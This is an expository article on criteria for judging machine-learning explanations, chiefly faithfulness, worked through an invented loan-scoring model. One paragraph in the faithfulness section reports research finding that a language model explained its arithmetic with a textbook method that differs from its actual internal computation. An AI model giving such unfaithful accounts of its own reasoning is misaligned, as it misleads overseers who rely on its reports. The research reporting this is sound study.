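# Criteria for evaluating explanations produced by interpretable machine learning methods

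## Explanation techniques and the need to judge their output

Interpretable machine learning tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A trained model can be seen as a function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a risk score or a label. An explanation relates the features of the input (the facts in the application, the pixels of the photograph) to that output in terms a person can follow. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, to justify its decisions to the people they affect, and to learn about the data it was trained on.

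Interpretability has no accepted mathematical definition. The chapter *Interpretability* in an older edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook gives two informal ones. Tim Miller defines it as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and Kim, Khanna and Koyejo define it as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person can do one without the other. For example, a clerk may learn to predict a model's refusals without knowing what causes them.

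Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the field's origins to the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet in the early nineteenth century and to mid-twentieth-century work on decision rules. Papers on "explainable AI" became common only around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The current edition of the textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)*, dated March 2025, covers more than twenty techniques.

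Explanations from these techniques are harder to check than to produce. Researchers can test a model of house prices against actual sale prices, but they rarely have a known correct explanation to compare with the one a technique produces. The main criteria they use instead are faithfulness (how accurately an explanation represents what the model does), stability (how little explanations change between similar inputs or repeated runs) and comprehensibility (how well the intended audience understands them).

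### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A developer can restrict training to models that people can read, such as a short decision tree, or can train any model and explain it afterwards ("post hoc"). Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* starts from this division. Some post-hoc techniques only change the inputs and observe the outputs, so they work on any model, while others need access to a neural network's internals. A local explanation covers one output, such as the rejection of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a dataset.

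These distinctions are not sharp. Molnar would apply the phrase "entirely interpretable" only to very short trees and linear models with very few features, if to anything. In a linear regression, multiplying a feature's value by its weight and subtracting the feature's average effect gives a Shapley value, which usually counts as a post-hoc explanation.

### A refused loan

A small invented lender makes the techniques easy to compare. Its model computes

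score = max(a, b) + 0.4c

where a is 1 if one credit bureau has recorded a default by the applicant and 0 if it has not, b is the same for another bureau, and c is 1 if the applicant has been in their job only a short time. The term max(a, b) is the larger of a and b, so a default counts once even if both bureaus have it on file. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.9. An applicant with a = b = c = 1 scores 1.4 and gets a refusal. The reference, meaning the case for comparison, is an applicant with a clean file, a = b = c = 0, who scores 0.

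Every part of this model is visible. A default at either bureau is enough to put an applicant over the threshold for refusal. Short employment adds 0.4 to the score but never changes a decision, because it leaves applicants without a default well under the threshold.

### What each technique computes

The oldest technique is to read the model itself. A linear regression computes β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, and the weight βⱼ is how much the output changes when xⱼ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. A decision tree is a series of splits, and the explanation of one output is the path from the top split to the answer. Molnar and colleagues point out that a regression with hundreds of features or a very deep tree is too large to read this way. In the lender's formula, the 0.4 on c is an ordinary weight, but max(a, b) is not a weighted sum. A tree can still reproduce the lender's decisions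 exactly if it looks at a, refuses if a is 1, and otherwise looks at b. For the refused applicant, the path stops at a before reaching b. A tree that looks at b first makes the same decision for everybody but gives b as the reason for this refusal.

**Partial dependence** is a global technique that shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. It sets that feature to the same value in every row of the dataset, runs the model on the altered rows, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* applies it to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Average predicted rentals rise with temperature up to 20 degrees Celsius, level off, and drop slightly around 30. Because the curve is an average, opposite effects in two halves of the data can cancel out and produce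 a flat line.

An explanation can also depend on combinations of inputs that rarely occur. Suppose one loan applicant in ten has a default at the second bureau. Switching a, which records a default at the first bureau, from 0 to 1 for everyone then raises the lender's average score by 0.9, because nine in ten applicants have no default at the second. But if the two bureaus mostly record the same defaults, few real applicants have a default at the first and none at the second, even though the average is based mostly on that combination.

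**Permutation feature importance** measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The procedure in Molnar's *Permutation Feature Importance* is to compute the model's error on test data, shuffle one feature's values across the rows, compute the error again, and report the ratio or difference. The scikit-learn Python library repeats the shuffle several times, and its documentation page, *Permutation feature importance*, warns that different error measures can rank the features differently. In one of Molnar's examples, logistic regression models classify penguins as male or female from their measurements, and shuffling body mass multiplies the error by 15.4. That number doesn't show whether the models are more likely to classify heavier penguins as male. Unlike partial dependence, permutation importance also requires the true outcomes.

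Correlated features share importance. Molnar describes a rain forecast in which the 8 a.m. temperature ranks first until the 9 a.m. temperature is added, and then both rank somewhere in the middle. The lender's bureaus can similarly hide each other's importance, since shuffling feature *a* doesn't change the score of anyone with a default at the other bureau.

**Surrogates** are simpler models that someone fits to the outputs of a complicated one and then reads in its place. A global surrogate imitates the model everywhere. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, imitates it near one input. As the chapter *LIME* describes it, the program makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and looks for the surrogate g that minimises

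loss(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, π is the closeness weighting and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice the user fixes the complexity by choosing how many features g may use. For text, the altered copies are missing some words. One of Molnar's examples is a YouTube comment that ends "visit my channel! ;)", to which a decision tree gave a 0.99 probability of being spam. LIME put a weight of 6.18 on "channel!" and zero on "visit".

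LIME has a width setting that controls how far "near" extends, and Molnar considers it the method's biggest problem. For tabular data, the Python version defaults to a width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar knows of no good reason for the 0.75. In a one-feature example in the same chapter, changing the width alone can reverse the sign of the effect.

The lender's model is simple enough to calculate the dependence exactly. Suppose the surrogate is fitted to all eight combinations of a, b and c, and each entry that differs from the applicant's multiplies a copy's weight by ε, a number between 0 and 1. The best-fitting linear surrogate has a coefficient of ε/(1 + ε) for both a and b, and 0.4 for c regardless of ε. When ε = 1, distance makes no difference and the explanation is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). As ε shrinks, the explanation approaches (0, 0, 0.4), so the coefficients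 for the two defaults approach 0 even though the defaults caused the refusal.

**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payout among players. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* treats the features as the players and the difference between the output being explained and the average output as the payout. In its example, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a flat, and the average prediction is €310,000. The nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the second-floor position nothing and the ban on cats −€50,000, which add up to the −€10,000 difference.

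To find these shares, imagine the features entering a room in random order. Features still outside take stand-in values from the reference data. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it enters:

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes feature j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their real values. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software nearly always estimates the sum from a sample.

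In the lender example, suppose every feature outside S takes the value 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this choice the single-reference value in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The three features can enter in six orders. In three of them, a comes before b and raises the score by 1. In the other three, b has already raised the score, so a adds nothing. So a averages 0.5, and so does b, by the same count, while c adds 0.4 every time. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which sum to the applicant's full 1.4.

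This is the only division with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the payout; features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares; a feature that never changes the output gets zero; and the shares for two games added together are the sums of the shares for each. These properties do not determine the reference, though. Comparing the applicant with someone whose only problem is a default at the second bureau (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) changes the values to (0, 0, 0.4). Molnar also warns against two common misreadings. A Shapley value is not the change in the prediction after dropping the feature from the model, and a positive value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

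**Gradient saliency** is used mostly for images. In its simplest form, described in Molnar's *Saliency Maps*, it runs the image through the network, computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, and displays the derivatives as a heat map. A large derivative means a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The method fails where the score has levelled off, because a neuron at its ceiling has a gradient of zero even if it contributed a great deal. The lender's model poses a different problem. If a could vary continuously, raising it slightly above 1 would raise the applicant's score, but lowering it slightly would do nothing because b is still 1. The derivative with respect to a therefore does not exist at this point, and software has to supply a number by convention.

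**Occlusion** covers part of the input and records how far the score falls. In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret moves a mask of 32 by 32 pixels over an image in steps of two pixels, using the image network VGG19. Lee (2022) connects occlusion with gradients by noting that multiplying each gradient by the input value approximates the effect of setting that input to zero. The approximation is good as long as the model is close to linear over that distance. For the lender, occlusion means removing one feature at a time. Setting only a or only b to 0 leaves the score at 1.4, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Setting c to 0 lowers the score to 1.0, so the result is (0, 0, 0.4).

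**Counterfactual explanations** show the original input beside a changed one that gets a different output, rather than giving scores. *Counterfactual Explanations*, a chapter from an older edition of Molnar's book, defines one as the smallest change to the feature values that moves the prediction to a chosen output. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025) brings several of the many methods for finding such a change together in one software package. For the refused applicant, the smallest counterfactual clears both defaults, a and b, and leaves short employment, c, unchanged. This lowers the score to 0.4, and the lender approves the loan. Clearing any single entry, or c together with one default, leaves the score at 1.0 or more.

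A related technique finds scoped rules, or "anchors", which are feature values that keep the output the same whatever values the other features take. For this applicant, a = 1 alone is an anchor, and so is b = 1 alone. This type of explanation is a rationale, which names some of the features as the reasons for an output.

### Different questions, different reasons

| Technique | Question it answers | Answer for the refused applicant |
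|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | How far does the score fall if only this entry goes to 0? | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| Shapley values, clean file as reference | What is this entry's share of the 1.4 points, averaged over all orders of entry? | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) |
| LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood | Which linear formula fits the scores of nearly identical applicants? | close to (0, 0, 0.4) |
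| Anchor | Which entries are enough for a refusal? | a alone, or b alone |
| Smallest counterfactual | What is the least change that reverses the refusal? | clear both a and b |

According to the first row, only short employment counted against the applicant, whereas according to the last it was irrelevant. The arithmetic is correct in every row. Removing a alone leaves the score unchanged, and clearing both defaults turns the refusal into an approval. The rows differ because they are answers to different questions. Which one the lender puts in the letter matters to the applicant, because somebody who reads (0, 0, 0.4), stays in the job for another year and applies again will score 1.0 and be refused again.

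Such disagreement is routine with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference and the stand-in values for absent features. In their view, the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed until those choices are stated.

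### Why there is no answer key

Real datasets record inputs and outcomes. The lender's files might show who applied and who later repaid, so a statistician can check the model's predictions against the repayments, but the files don't record the true importance of a. Inspecting the model doesn't help either, even though it is a single line of arithmetic in this case. The formula gives the score for every possible applicant, but it doesn't determine whether a should be assigned an importance of 0, 0.5 or 1 for this one.

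With larger models, a person cannot follow even the arithmetic. In *Saliency Maps*, Molnar gives the VGG-16 network a photograph of ramen, which it correctly labels "soup bowl". SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, highlights some of the ingredients and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the egg and chopsticks together, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, but Molnar concludes that "we just do not know".

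Asking people to mark the right regions would not solve this. A person can say what makes an image a picture of soup, but the network may have used other features, and a good explanation would then have to show those. The chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* concludes that real-world data has no ground truth for explanations, and that researchers can only generate something resembling it with simulated data.

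Even so, some explanations are plainly wrong once the question and the reference are fixed. For example, a program that returned (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) as the lender's Shapley values would have a bug. But without an answer key, explanations cannot be given a single benchmark score as prediction models can.

### Levels of evaluation and a list of properties

*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* describes three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 for sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use. At the application level, the intended users try the explanation in the real task. Molnar's example is software that marks fractures in X-rays, which radiologists would test. A good baseline is how well a person would explain the same decision. At the human level, lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the best of several explanations. These tests are cheaper, and participants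 are easier to find. At the function level, nobody takes part and a computed quantity stands in for quality, so the score is only as good as the human studies that justify it. For example, if earlier studies have shown that users understand decision trees, tree depth can serve as the measure, with shorter trees scoring better as long as they still predict well.

Molnar lists properties for judging explanation techniques and their explanations, taken from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), but cautions that it is unclear how to measure some of them correctly. Four of the properties describe the technique. Expressive power is the form its explanations can take, such as rules, trees, weighted sums or sentences. Translucency is how much the technique relies on looking inside the model. Portability is the range of models it can handle, which is wider for techniques that look inside less. Algorithmic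 complexity is how much computation it takes to produce an explanation. The other nine properties describe individual explanations.

| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the explanation predicts outcomes on unseen data |
| Fidelity | How closely the explanation approximates the model's own outputs |
| Consistency | How alike the explanations of different models with similar predictions are |
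| Stability | How little explanations of one model change between similar inputs |
| Comprehensibility | How well people understand the explanation |
| Certainty | Whether the explanation shows how confident the model is, and how uncertain the explanation itself is |
| Degree of importance | Whether it is clear which parts of the explanation matter most |
| Novelty | Whether the explanation shows that the input lies far from the training data |
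| Representativeness | How many inputs the explanation covers, from a single one to all of them |

Some properties matter more than others. Molnar calls an explanation with low fidelity useless for explaining the model, and considers comprehensibility extremely important but hard even to define. High consistency is not always desirable. The two trees that reproduce the lender's decisions agree about every applicant, but one relies on a where the other relies on b, so accurate explanations of them should differ.

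### Reward functions and how developers learn them

Some models are built to control other systems. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that plays a game or controls a robot, repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. Rewards t steps ahead are usually multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

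A designer can write the reward function for a board game by hand, with 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Nobody has a formula for considerate driving or a helpful answer, so developers learn those reward functions from people.

Demonstrations are one source of reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of someone doing a task and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour scores at least as well as the alternatives. The recordings alone don't determine which function to choose. For example, a function that gives zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, including the demonstrated one, so the algorithm needs another principle for choosing among the candidates.

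Another source is preferences. A person sees two stretches of behaviour, or two answers from a language model to the same question, and picks the better one. The developer then fits the reward function to a large number of such choices, usually on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that

P(the person prefers 1 to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that the function gives to the two options. When the function scores a language model's responses, developers call it a reward model. Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ affects the probability, so adding 5 to both leaves every predicted choice as it was.

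A learned reward function takes an input and returns a number, so the techniques above apply to it as they do to the lender's score. But people usually want to know what behaviour the reward function will produce, and the numbers these techniques give are a loose guide to that. Suppose an agent's entire reward were the negative of the lender's score, so that the agent learned to keep the score low. Doubling this reward would double every Shapley value but leave the agent's best policy unchanged.

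## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process" in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an often-cited opinion piece about language-processing systems. They add that the field has no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them, so it is easier to begin with the properties that people confuse with faithfulness.

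### Right about the world, right about the model

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, separate two sources of error. A model may describe the data badly (low predictive accuracy), which ordinary test scores measure. An explanation may then describe the model badly (low descriptive accuracy). Descriptive accuracy is their term for faithfulness. They add relevancy, which an explanation has if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may want different explanations of the same genomics model, though the explanations should not contradict each other.

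An explanation can have one kind of accuracy without the other. Suppose people with defaults at two bureaus repay less often than people with a default at one. The lender's formula ignores this difference, because max(a, b) counts a default only once. An explanation in which each default adds to the risk would be right about borrowers but wrong about the formula. A loan officer who checked it against repayment records would find that it matched them, but would still not know why the model refuses people. Someone who wants to learn about borrowers needs both kinds of accuracy. For an audit of the lender, descriptive accuracy matters more, and Murdoch and colleagues make the same point about checking models for fairness.

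### Convincing explanations

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. For example, a model might detect pneumonia in chest X-rays mainly from a marker that one hospital, which treats the sickest patients, prints in the corner of its images. A heat map highlighting the cloudy part of the lung would satisfy most radiologists but misrepresent what the model relied on. A map highlighting the corner would be correct, even though it would look absurd. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that clinicians may use an explanation to find out whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Here, only the map highlighting the corner would show them that it does not.

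Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. Cloudy lungs would justify a diagnosis of pneumonia, but they do not explain this model's diagnosis because it was not based on them.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. The answer is correct and the explanation is plausible, but the explanation does not match the computation the researchers found. Their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so the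 comparison is limited to that fraction.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they wouldn't need the explanation. Reasons that people have marked as correct cannot be the standard either, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. People can still take part in a test of faithfulness if their opinions don't supply the score.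 In one measure that Jacovi and Goldberg list, people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, and the score comes from comparing their predictions with the real output.

Some researchers object to giving faithfulness this much weight. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting fake reviews, argues for judging explanations by the meaning users take from them, since users may find a faithful explanation opaque or arbitrary. It also concedes that explanations people like may have little connection with what the model did. The paper's argument supports adding users' understanding as a criterion but not dropping faithfulness, because a radiologist would conclude from the convincing heat map that the model examines lungs, even if it does not.

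### True but incomplete

A letter that gives the refused applicant "default at the first bureau" as the reason is accurate about the file and the formula, but it leaves out the second default, which would have led to a refusal by itself. US lending rules treat accuracy and completeness as separate duties. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the reasons in a refusal notice must accurately describe factors the creditor considered or scored, and the notice may not omit any principal reason.

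Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful depends on what the reader takes it to mean. If the rationale "a" means that a is enough for a refusal, it is true, since the lender refuses anyone with a = 1. But if it means that the refusal depends on a, it is false, since the lender would still refuse this applicant with a = 0. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but an incompletely specified one. It doesn't determine which claim a rationale or a set of scores makes, so the purpose of the explanation must determine that.

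In their own lending example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, measured in log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points. The notice correctly identifies the largest shares of the score but omits the corrections that would lower it most.

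A heat map may correctly show which part of an image a network uses and still be incomplete, because it leaves out what the network does with that part. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". At the other extreme, a printout of every weight in the network leaves out nothing, but few people could learn anything from it.

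### Fidelity, worked through

Fidelity puts a number on the faithfulness of a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the model's. When all eight combinations of a, b and c count equally, the linear surrogate for the lender's scores has the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), as before. With its constant term, the formula is

0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.4c

| Defaults on file | Short employment | Number of inputs | Lender's score and decision | Surrogate's score and decision |
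|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 | 0, approve | 0.25, approve |
| None | Yes | 1 | 0.4, approve | 0.65, approve |
| One | No | 2 | 1.0, refuse | 0.75, approve |
| One | Yes | 2 | 1.4, refuse | 1.15, refuse |
| Two | No | 1 | 1.0, refuse | 1.25, refuse |
| Two | Yes | 1 | 1.4, refuse | 1.65, refuse |

The surrogate's score is 0.25 too high or too low on every input, so its mean squared error is 0.0625. The lender's scores have a variance of 0.2275. R-squared, the share of that variance the surrogate accounts for, is 1 − 0.0625/0.2275, or about 0.73. The surrogate makes the same decision as the lender on six of the eight inputs. It would approve people with one default and a settled job, whom the lender refuses.

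The surrogate agrees with the lender in six of eight cases, but a rule of refusing everybody would agree just as often. Moving the surrogate's cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the agreement to eight of eight without changing any of its weights. A fidelity score therefore means little without a baseline and a statement of which outputs it compares.

The surrogate's main fault is not visible in any of these numbers. Its weights imply that clearing one default always lowers the score by 0.5, but in the lender's formula the reduction is 1 if the other bureau has no default on file and 0 if it does. The refused applicant's two entries are redundant, and no weighted sum can express that. The weights are correct as the applicant's Shapley values and mislead only someone who uses them to predict the effect of correcting a single entry.

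Fidelity also depends on which applicants go into the calculation. Suppose the bureaus have agreed on every applicant so far, so that a always equals b. Then a + 0.4c and b + 0.4c both match every score exactly. Both surrogates have perfect fidelity, although each leaves out a bureau that the lender uses. When somebody with a default only at the second bureau applies, the first surrogate gives a score of 0, but the lender refuses the loan.

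### Same outputs, different computation

Rudin notes that models predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the datasets she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model quite well by using the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, even if the model has no access to race. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. It fitted a linear model that included race, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin does not claim to know that COMPAS doesn't depend on race, only that the linear model couldn't establish that it does.

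Some researchers nevertheless accept a definition based on behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition has the advantage that anyone can test an explanation without looking inside the model. But the rule about race might pass the test, since it would help an observer guess the model's predictions.

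The alternative is to require that the explanation match the computation inside the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can fail that test while reproducing the outputs well. Transcoders stand in for one layer of a neural network and are easier to read because few of their units are active at a time. The original network in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each input separately. In 5% of the transcoder's training examples, the input is the same pattern, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learns a unit that recognises this whole pattern, because training favours using one unit over three. The original network has no such unit. Olah worries that the two mechanisms may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In this small example, also penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives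 and the network's largely fixed the problem.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a related fault in a tool that connects several layers. In a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew, the tool rewrote multi-step computations as sums of one-step ones, and the result still matched the model's behaviour.

How closely an explanation must follow the computation depends on its use. The expression a + b − ab equals max(a, b) whenever a and b are 0 or 1, so an explanation that used the first would be right about every possible applicant even if the software evaluated the second, and the lender has no reason to care which. Researchers can rarely establish agreement on every possible input for a large model, so they test a sample. Evidence about the internal computation then helps them judge whether the agreement will hold for other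 inputs. This evidence also matters when the question is whether a decision used particular information, such as race.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg examined the faithfulness tests that researchers were using in 2020 to find the working definitions behind them. They identified three assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It justifies using fidelity and implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions. The two trees that reproduce the lender's decisions are a counterexample, because accurate explanations of them differ.

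The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations of such inputs should be similar too. This assumption is the basis for treating stability as a condition of faithfulness. But the lender gives the same score, 1.4, to the applicant with a = b = c = 1 and to one who differs only in having b = 0. Clearing a would get the second applicant a loan but would not help the first.

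The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently to the output. Tests that delete the highest-ranked features and observe how the output changes rely on this assumption. In the lender's formula, the contribution of *a* depends on *b*, so the assumption does not hold there.

Because the assumptions hold only in part, it is easy to find cases where a given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider looking for such cases unproductive because they are to be expected. An explanation that simplifies the model loses information, so it must diverge from the model's reasoning for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for one task, model or region of the inputs but not for another.

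*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. An attribution is faithful relative to a stated set of changes and a tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and if training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. For the refused applicant, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) exactly predict the effect of clearing both defaults, which lowers the score by 1.0, but are wrong by 0.5 about clearing either one alone. With a tolerance of 0.1, they meet the prediction requirement for the first change and fail it for the second.

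An explanation must be testable even if faithfulness is a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts this graded view but argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Researchers have not agreed on which checks to use. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

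### Must explanations of black boxes be wrong?

Rudin draws a harsher conclusion from the gap between explanation and model. The argument runs as follows.

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model meant to reproduce most of its behaviour.
2. If this separate model were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.
3. So the explanation of a real black box differs from it for some inputs.
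4. Users can't be certain which inputs those are. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and it could be the one in front of the user.
5. People who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either, and should use a readable model for high-stakes decisions.

A completely faithful global surrogate would equal the model, but a local explanation only has to match the model on some inputs. For anyone with a default on file, the lender's score is exactly 1 + 0.4c, which is simpler than the full model and correct for all six inputs it covers. A counterfactual is not a replacement model at all, and the lender can check that clearing both defaults would lead to approval by running the model once. These points only partly answer the worry about users. The boundary of the local formula is obvious here because the whole model is visible, but for a neural network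 somebody has to estimate where a local explanation stops holding. Sullivan (2024) also points out in *SIDEs* that a true counterfactual may be badly chosen, since a method has to pick a few from the many that are true.

Other replies accept that explanations are partly false but deny that this makes them useless. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) quotes the statistician George Box's remark that "All models are wrong but some are useful". *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) treats surrogates, like scientific models, as an indirect route to objective understanding. The philosopher Will Fleisher, whose view Sullivan examines, compares the simplifications in methods such as LIME to those of the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they did not interact. The law still explains how gases behave at low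 pressure and high temperature, where the interactions hardly matter.

Sullivan agrees that a simplification can be acceptable even if it is false, but asks for evidence that it distorts only what makes no difference. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed this test because, to reduce computation, it let pollution from roads spread only 5 kilometres while pollution from farms travelled much further. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution.

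One test Sullivan proposes is to remove any or all of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the decision stays the same. The anchor a = 1 passes because the lender still refuses the applicant when b, c or both are set to 0. The attribution (0, 0, 0.4) treats a and b as irrelevant but fails because removing both reverses the decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to real methods. For the simpler test of matching outputs, Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model. The defence by analogy with science therefore works in principle, but it must be shown to hold for each method and purpose. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that these methods are still accused of merely rationalising decisions after the fact.

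Murdoch and colleagues expect the readable models Rudin recommends to predict less well on some complex data. Rudin calls a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers had described attention, the weights a language model gives each word, as inherently interpretable before experiments cast doubt on this.

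The same doubt has also arisen about language models trained to have very few non-zero connections so that people can trace their workings. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates the main results of that approach and presents evidence that the small circuits extracted from these models do not reflect their true computations. The circuits come from pruning the trained models further, so they are simplified explanations of a larger network. The doubt does not extend to Rudin's three rules, because they are the whole model and a judge could apply them by hand.

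## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

A judge can check a model made of three short rules by reading it. When a model can't be checked this way, researchers usually change the input in a way that should affect the output if the explanation is right, run the model again, and compare the two outputs. Several measures of faithfulness use this method, but they often rank the same explanations differently.

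In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the label it chose. For the refused applicant, s(x) is 1.4, and removing an entry means setting it to 0, its value in a clean file. The formulas follow the versions Shanklin and colleagues collected from the literature.

### Keeping the reasons or taking them away

Two measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 apply to a rationale R, a set of features named as the reasons for an output:

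sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency tests whether R alone is enough to support the output. Lower values are better because they mean that removing everything except R hardly lowered the score. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on R, so higher values are better.

Two one-feature rationales for the refusal are {a} (the default at the first bureau) and {c} (short employment). Keeping only a gives a score of 1.0, so the sufficiency of {a} is 0.4. Keeping only c gives a score of 0.4, so the sufficiency of {c} is 1.0. Lower sufficiency values are better, so {a} is the better rationale on this measure. Comprehensiveness, where higher values are better, reverses the order. Removing a leaves the score at 1.4, because the second default is still on file, so {a} gets 0. Removing c lowers the score to 1.0, so {c} gets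 0.4.

Both results are correct, but they conflict partly because each rationale is limited to one feature. The rationale {a, b} has the same sufficiency as {a}, 0.4, and a comprehensiveness of 1.0, which is better than either single-feature rationale.

### Predicting the size of the change

A feature attribution gives each feature a number, so it can make a more precise claim. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the numbers as predictions of how much the score will change:

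infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is a change subtracted from the input, drawn from a distribution the user chooses. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds the results, which gives a predicted change in the model's output. The rest of the bracket is the actual change in output, so infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, and lower values are better.

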